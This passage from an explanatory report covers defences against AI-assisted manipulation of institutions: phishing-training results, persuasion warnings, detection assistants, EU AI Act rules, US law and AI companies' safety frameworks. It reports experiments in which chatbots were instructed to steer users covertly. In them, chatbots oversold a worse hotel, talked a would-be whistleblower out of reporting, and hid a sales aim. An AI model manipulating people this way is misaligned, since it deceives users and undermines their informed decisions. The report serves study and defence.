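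Trained staff failed the email tests 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. On a simple average of the ten test emails, roughly 14% of the untrained group and 12% of the trained groups clicked. An attacker needs only one click, and training lowers the chance that at least one of ten recipients clicks only from about 78% to 72%. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. About 31% of people clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy, with or without training, while under 2% of the untrained group clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password.

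One reason is that staff spent little time on the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual course, supplied by KnowBe4, had no detectable benefit either.

The test emails may even do some harm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 test campaigns on 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the page that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next test by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They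 think a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The effect largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or told staff clearly how to report a suspicious email. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased the effect.

Training employees to report suspicious emails may be better than training them not to click, because one report can protect colleagues who would have clicked. In one university's tests, recipients reported only 5.6% of the test emails. However, 43% of those who reported one test also reported the next, compared with 4% of those who hadn't, so a firm may already have a small group of employees who reliably report.

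Short warnings about persuasion have worked better than phishing training, though in a different setting. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences saying that a language model can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. The warning reduced the shift in their views by about 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect.

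The effect was about two points on the 100-point scale, so "half" means half of a modest shift. The two researchers haven't yet published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. People also read the warning immediately before the chat, which an office can't easily arrange, and workers who see the same notice every morning will stop reading it. Still, although labels saying that a machine wrote something didn't make it less persuasive, warning people that the machine might be trying to steer them did reduce its influence.

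Longer briefings, an approach called inoculation or prebunking, describe the manipulator's methods in advance and can reach people cheaply. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating to about 5.4 million YouTube users. But learning to recognise a technique may not improve people's judgement. In five studies with 7,286 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true from false only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

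Briefings also have to hold people's attention. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 15% of those assigned to a briefing on manipulators' strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups. Most of the briefing group's dropouts left on the briefing pages, even though participants were paid.

### Making the decision harder to steer

Helen can also change how she decides, so that a persuasive message matters less. She could ask for advice on Tom's project from someone who doesn't report to Ruth and hasn't read Ruth's briefing. An adviser who reads the briefing first will repeat Ruth's selection of facts.

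Written reasons help if they record where each fact came from. If the minutes include "source: Ruth" after both "the project is late" and "customers have lost interest", Helen can see which plausible claims she hasn't checked, and Tom has something definite to answer. The benefit disappears if Helen lets an AI assistant write the reasons after she has decided, since a language model can justify either choice convincingly.

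Delaying a decision protects against tiredness, flattery and false deadlines, which lose force within a few days. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer warnings, which found that people were two to three times more likely to make an informed choice when the warning briefly blocked a risky action. An organisation needs a delay only before steps it can't undo, such as dismissing a team or sending money abroad. For reversible decisions, a delay may do more harm than good. Someone who wants to stall a project could also exploit the rule.

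Organisations also need people to say when something seems wrong. A member of staff who clicks on a bad link will hide it if her firm punishes people for doing so. Someone who suspects a manager needs a way to report it without going through that manager, and some assurance that she won't lose her job. In one of Pi and colleagues' simulations, a user wanted to report misconduct at work. The malicious assistant praised his father's integrity, warned that he would become known as a troublemaker, and then presented a quieter course as the safe one. Staff who turn to a chatbot before they speak up may never use the firm's formal protections.

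It helps to send reports of odd requests to one place. A recipient can easily explain away one strange message from "legal", but an officer who receives six such reports in a month can see a pattern. Similarly, the dissident Wolfgang Templin saw through the Stasi's forged cards when he had a pile of them.

### Assistants that watch for manipulation

Software could also warn people during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a cartoon dog assistant that appeared beside a chatbot and barked when a separate model detected one of five manipulative patterns. They tested it on 150 people who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to misbehave. For example, the chatbot described a more expensive, lower-rated hotel in glowing terms and suggested putting internal messages and client names in the presentation.

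Without warnings, people went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% when they saw warnings they could dismiss. Making people type a reply to each warning seemed to work less well (63.0%), though this could be due to chance. Briefing them beforehand had no significant effect. Four in five participants never marked any message as manipulative, so the warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Each group had only about 30 people, and even the best group followed the steering more than half the time.

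The warnings that Smith and colleagues tested had a larger effect, but their system read the tactics from the manipulating model's own plan. Their result is better read as an estimate of what warnings could achieve with perfect detection. The dog had to judge from the conversation, so it is closer to what a firm could install today.

An AI assistant that watches for manipulation has to read everything, including confidential work, though running the model on the firm's own computers would keep the text inside the firm. False alarms can push staff away from good advice, and if they are frequent, staff learn to ignore the warnings. Whoever configures the assistant also gains influence over what staff distrust, so a department that ran it might set it to flag a rival's emails more often.

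### Which defences are cheap, and whom do others shut out?

| Defence | Main cost | Legitimate people it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back on a known number | Minutes for each large payment | Few; new suppliers wait longer |
| Second approver | A colleague's time | Nobody |
| Contacting a sample of senders | Some days of staff work | Nobody, if silence doesn't count against a sender |
| Naming the source of each fact | A few words in the minutes | Sources who need anonymity |
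| Short warning before an AI chat | Almost nothing | Nobody |
| Delay before irreversible steps | Days, sometimes a lost opportunity | People with a genuine emergency |
| Identity documents for commenters | A secure system and people's privacy | People without documents or afraid to be named |
| Rejecting text that a detector flags | Almost nothing for the organisation | Honest writers, especially those who used software to help |

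The defence in the last row is the one to avoid. It puts little burden on the office that adopts it only because the burden falls on the people it wrongly rejects. Phishing tests shut nobody out, but they take up a lot of staff time for a very small gain.

Strict identity checks are hard to judge because they exclude some people, but a public body that never asks for proof of identity can't trust its totals for and against a proposal. It can avoid most of the exclusion by reading every comment, including anonymous ones, for facts or objections it had missed, and counting only comments from confirmed people in the totals. A nurse can then point out a danger at her hospital without giving her name, and a campaign with 20,000 invented supporters adds nothing to the count.

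## What do laws and AI companies' own rules require?

A public body can refuse to count unconfirmed comments, but it can't fine the company that faked them. Some governments can, and AI companies can cut off customers who use their products to deceive people. The European Union's law, the broadest, bans some manipulative AI systems, but many of the schemes described so far would not meet the conditions for the ban.

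### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices the Act prohibits. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The manipulation ban, as originally proposed, covered only "subliminal" techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

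Under the final wording, in Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if it meets all four conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each condition but don't bind the courts.

The ban covers putting an AI system on the market, bringing it into service and using it, so it applies both to the company that builds a chatbot and to the company that uses it on customers. It still applies if the system is released as free, open-source software. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users, but Ruth couldn't rely on that exemption because she uses AI at work.

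For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A subliminal technique works outside people's awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. A manipulative technique undermines people's free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a moment of weakness, and it can count even if people notice it but can't resist it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Nobody has to have planned the use of these techniques, because a system may learn to manipulate from its training data. A chatbot that only gets a fact wrong will usually fall outside the ban if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards.

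The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. In practice, it has to impair their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. Regulators only have to show that this is likely, not that it has already happened. They normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can look at one person's reaction if the manipulation is tailored to that person. The Commission also draws on EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way. Ruth's thirty-page briefing was misleading in this way, although it was accurate.

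Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators weigh how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The effect on each person has to be material, so a chatbot that tricked a million people out of 50 cents each might escape the ban. The guidelines mention damage to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals, so it's unclear whether an institution counts as a victim if it only makes a worse decision.

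A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone can experience it, and Helen's tiredness on a Friday presumably doesn't either. Exploiting either one could still fall under the main ban.

Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 7% limit applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. National regulators enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

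The bans allow some defensive work. Laboratory research on how AI manipulates people falls outside the Act. Employers may also send staff fake phishing emails as training, since these are unlikely to cause significant harm.

### A sales chatbot and a comment campaign

Two hypothetical cases show how the conditions work together. In one, a software company's chatbot offers a purchasing officer a neutral comparison of three products, although the company has instructed it to steer her towards the company's own. In the other, a consultant in an EU country uses AI to write 20,000 letters to a regulator and sends them in the names of people who never agreed to this.

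| Condition | Sales chatbot | Comment campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody markets or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It uses a manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since it hides its aim | Probably, since the senders are false |
| It distorts an informed decision | Plausibly | Plausibly, but hard to prove for each official |
| Significant harm is likely | Usually not | Only through the effects of the decision |

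The sales chatbot will usually fall outside the rule because the last condition requires significant harm. If all three products are adequate, the officer's firm loses very little. The e-book chatbot that hid its sales pitch nearly doubled the share of people who chose sponsored books, but none of them came close to significant harm. The rule might apply if the software company's chatbot talked the owner of a small business into a contract that bankrupted her.

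Other laws can apply below that threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm, but it protects consumers, and the purchasing officer is buying for a firm. A separate directive gives firms some protection against misleading advertising.

The comment campaign is harder to judge. If the letters defeat a rule that would have reduced air pollution, some people may become ill as a result. A lawyer could call this significant harm, but she would have to show that the letters changed the votes and that the votes led to the illnesses. In Southern California, nobody has established whether the emails changed even one vote. The ban also wouldn't apply if the consultant paid students to write the letters by hand. EU data protection law might still apply, because he used people's names without their consent.

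### Which AI content people must disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires people to disclose some uses of AI even if no one is harmed. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) explains that Article 50 contains four separate duties, which a single system can trigger together.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI that talks to people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
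| Makers of AI that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Organisations that use AI to read people's emotions or sort them by biometric data | Tell the people affected | 2 August 2026 |
| Organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest | Say that AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |

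The later date for older systems comes from a 2026 amendment, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The same amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit, to 2 December 2027 or later. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) warns companies not to assume that the amendment postponed the disclosure duties too. The amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), but these concern sexual images, not the kind of manipulation discussed here.

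The duties would do little against either of the invented schemes. The sales chatbot can say it is an AI without revealing whose product it has to promote. In the experiments on defences, labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, but a warning that a chatbot might have its own motives did. The Act requires disclosure that AI is involved, but not a warning about its possible motives.

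The consultant could argue that a letter to a regulator isn't a publication. The duty to label text also has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Machine-readable marks should help platforms more than officials, since a mark may not survive retyping or rewording. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions a voluntary code of practice that gives companies guidance on marking.

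### Harmful manipulation in the 2025 Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to protecting institutions. The Commission published it in July 2025 to help makers of models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that makers of the most powerful models must always assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

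The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A bank chairman or a member of a regulator's board could therefore be a target, even if nobody else sees the message. Companies that sign must test their models for the risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and reduce it if a model exceeds that level.

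Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The 2026 amendment didn't suspend the Act's underlying duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). But the Code applies only to the makers of models, so it gives regulators no way to pursue a consultant who uses one to manipulate an institution.

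### How American law treats the same conduct

The United States has no general federal ban on AI manipulation and relies mainly on older laws against lying for gain. The federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over phone lines or the internet, whether the thief clones a voice with AI or mimics it unaided. A Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since April 2024, forbids impersonating a business or government body in commerce. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a law that restricts automated calls.

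These laws apply more clearly to stealing company money than to manipulating a public decision. In 2020 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two officials who had closed traffic lanes on a bridge to punish a mayor, because their scheme had not aimed at money or property. Someone who deceives a board into rejecting a pollution rule could make the same argument. Another federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the federal government about something important, which could cover comments submitted to a federal agency under false names. It generally wouldn't cover letters to a county commission or a regional air board.

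California's bot law, in force since 2019, doesn't fit the emails sent to the Southern California board. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and a board's vote on gas heaters isn't an election. The law also defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or nearly all, not the work of a person, and it applies to public websites and apps. An email to an agency under a resident's real name would probably meet neither test, even if AI wrote every word.

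California's separate law on online impersonation applies when someone poses as a real person without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. A campaign could argue that the law doesn't cover it because it meant only to persuade. State senator Christopher Cabaldon has proposed a bill on AI comments that could address these gaps.

Marcum and Paine report that in October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a government body that advises agencies on procedure, asked for views on how agencies process public comments on proposed rules. The request concerns federal rulemaking, so it wouldn't directly help a regional board, and the Conference can recommend changes but can't impose them.

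In a notice giving advice on mass comments, the Administrative Conference of the United States (2021) also cited a Supreme Court ruling that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments. An agency can't ignore a batch of comments that it suspects AI wrote, because one of them may contain a point it has to answer. The way comments are counted is easier to reform. Marcum and Paine note that until recently people could raise the official counter of submitted comments on regulations.gov to any number they liked without writing any comments.

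### Who pursues foreign campaigns?

American efforts to track foreign influence have shrunk. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, lost its funding in December 2024, and the department closed the center's successor in April 2025. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Later that year the Director of National Intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* (2026), an opinion article, says that nothing has yet replaced the lost functions.

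The officials who closed the State Department's office accused it of censoring Americans. The Cipher Brief accepts that such work raises real constitutional questions, since foreign posts mix with Americans' own. It proposes a new body that would identify machine-made foreign content without ruling on whether it is true. That would answer part of the objection, but someone would still have to decide which accounts are foreign, and an American's opinion could be labelled foreign propaganda by mistake.

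The EU has moved the other way. In March 2026 its diplomatic service, the EEAS, which counts foreign influence incidents, published a plan to deter them by making them expensive to run. The plan describes a campaign as a supply chain, with paymasters and contractors at one end, websites and accounts in the middle and published content at the other, so that officials can look for the point where pressure would do the most damage.

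The plan relies on four tools. Sanctions can freeze assets, ban travel and cut off services such as web hosting. Police and prosecutors can act when a campaign involves crimes such as fraud or illegal financing. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can fine large platforms that fail to deal with serious risks, and platforms can remove accounts that break their rules. The fourth tool is public resilience, which includes exposing campaigns and teaching people to recognise them.

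The EEAS can cite several actions against information manipulation and fake accounts. The EU has sanctioned about 150 people and organisations for information manipulation under its Ukraine-related measures, and more than 60 under two other sets of measures. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and dismantled a network that had supplied 49 million fake accounts for various schemes. TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 fake accounts during Moldova's elections.

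These figures measure how much the authorities did, but not whether this deterred anyone. Several of those sanctioned have links to the operations that EEAS analysed for 2025, so the sanctions either came too late or failed to stop them. Deterrence also depends on funders noticing that a campaign is no longer worth its cost, and operators can hide this by inflating their reports, as Dark Clark's did.

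The EEAS describes foreign manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, which limits what police can do. EU governments can still impose sanctions, which require a unanimous political decision but no criminal conviction. The EEAS says sanctions target the people and structures behind a campaign, not speech. But the effects it lists include blocking broadcasts, which a broadcaster may experience as a restriction on speech.

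### Rules set by AI companies

AI companies can act without proving a crime, because customers agree to their terms. Their usage rules limit what customers may do, and their safety frameworks set out when a company should hold back a model because of what it can do.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. The company then has to show that its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model widely. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues show how the company measures such abilities. The threshold is very high, and a model that helped a thousand people each get a project cancelled through manipulation would probably fall below it.

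OpenAI went in the opposite direction by removing persuasion, in April 2025, from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which governs the most dangerous abilities of its models. The framework had originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. Under the new version, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

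OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Some evidence supports its reasoning. In the large British experiments of 2025, more than half of GPT-4o's persuasive effect had faded after a month. Training also made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger one, so holding back a large model might achieve little. But investigations begin after release, and they find campaigns more easily than manipulation in private conversations. A company that doesn't measure a model's persuasiveness before release may also miss a sudden increase.

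Anthropic's usage policy from September 2025 forbids fraud, impersonation and political activity that misrepresents its source or scale. It also forbids sending officials large numbers of automated messages that hide their artificial origin. The invented comment campaign fits this description almost exactly, and Anthropic wouldn't need to prove that the letters harmed anyone. OpenAI's ban on lobbying is broader in one respect. Taken literally, it covers letters from an honest group as well as those from a fake movement.

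Companies enforce these rules mainly by closing accounts, as OpenAI did with the Burke Institute's operators. A banned customer can open another account, move to a competitor or run a model that needs no account. The Cipher Brief notes that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models for anyone to download, under a licence that allows any use. DeepSeek can't shut off a copy on someone's own computer. The law still applies to the person who uses it, but it can be enforced only if investigators can find them.

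### Should rules target the method or the harm?

The main dispute is whether rules should forbid manipulative methods or only the damage they cause. A rule about methods can apply before any damage is done. It also covers Ruth's deception of Helen, which wrongs Helen even if cancelling Tom's project turns out well. Damage to an institution may take years to appear and have many causes, so a rule that requires proof of harm may never apply.

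Forbidden methods are hard to define. *Regulating AI* (2024) criticises Article 5 for using ambiguous terms and not specifying which manipulation techniques it covers. The guidelines have since added examples, but the difficulty remains. When Smith and colleagues had two people mark manipulation in conversations, the two often disagreed. A strict rule against appeals to guilt or fear would forbid messages that most people accept, such as a charity's photograph of a hungry child or a frightening public health campaign.

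A rule about harm would allow these messages, and it could cover damage done without any obvious trick. A ban on manipulative cues, by contrast, would have missed most of what Google DeepMind's chatbot wrote when it had only a covert goal. But a rule based only on harm could also penalise someone whose honest, accurate argument persuaded people to make a choice that ended badly. The EU avoids this by requiring both a forbidden method and significant harm. That protects honest persuasion, but it allows the sales chatbot and probably the comment campaign.

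Both kinds of rule raise free speech problems. Officials could label their critics' arguments manipulative, and to punish harmful arguments they would have to decide which political outcomes count as harm, which a government may think includes losing an election. American courts are especially wary of giving officials this power. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous campaign leaflets, and in 2012 it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, while accepting that the government may punish fraud. These limits bind governments, so they don't stop a private company from banning lobbying on its own service.

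The objection is weaker against rules about facts that an official can check without judging the argument, such as whether a named sender agreed to a letter, who paid for a campaign or whose product a chatbot has to promote. But a rule that made campaigns name their funders could expose a small group's donors to retaliation. It also wouldn't address a one-sided case that Ruth writes with a chatbot and sends under her own name.
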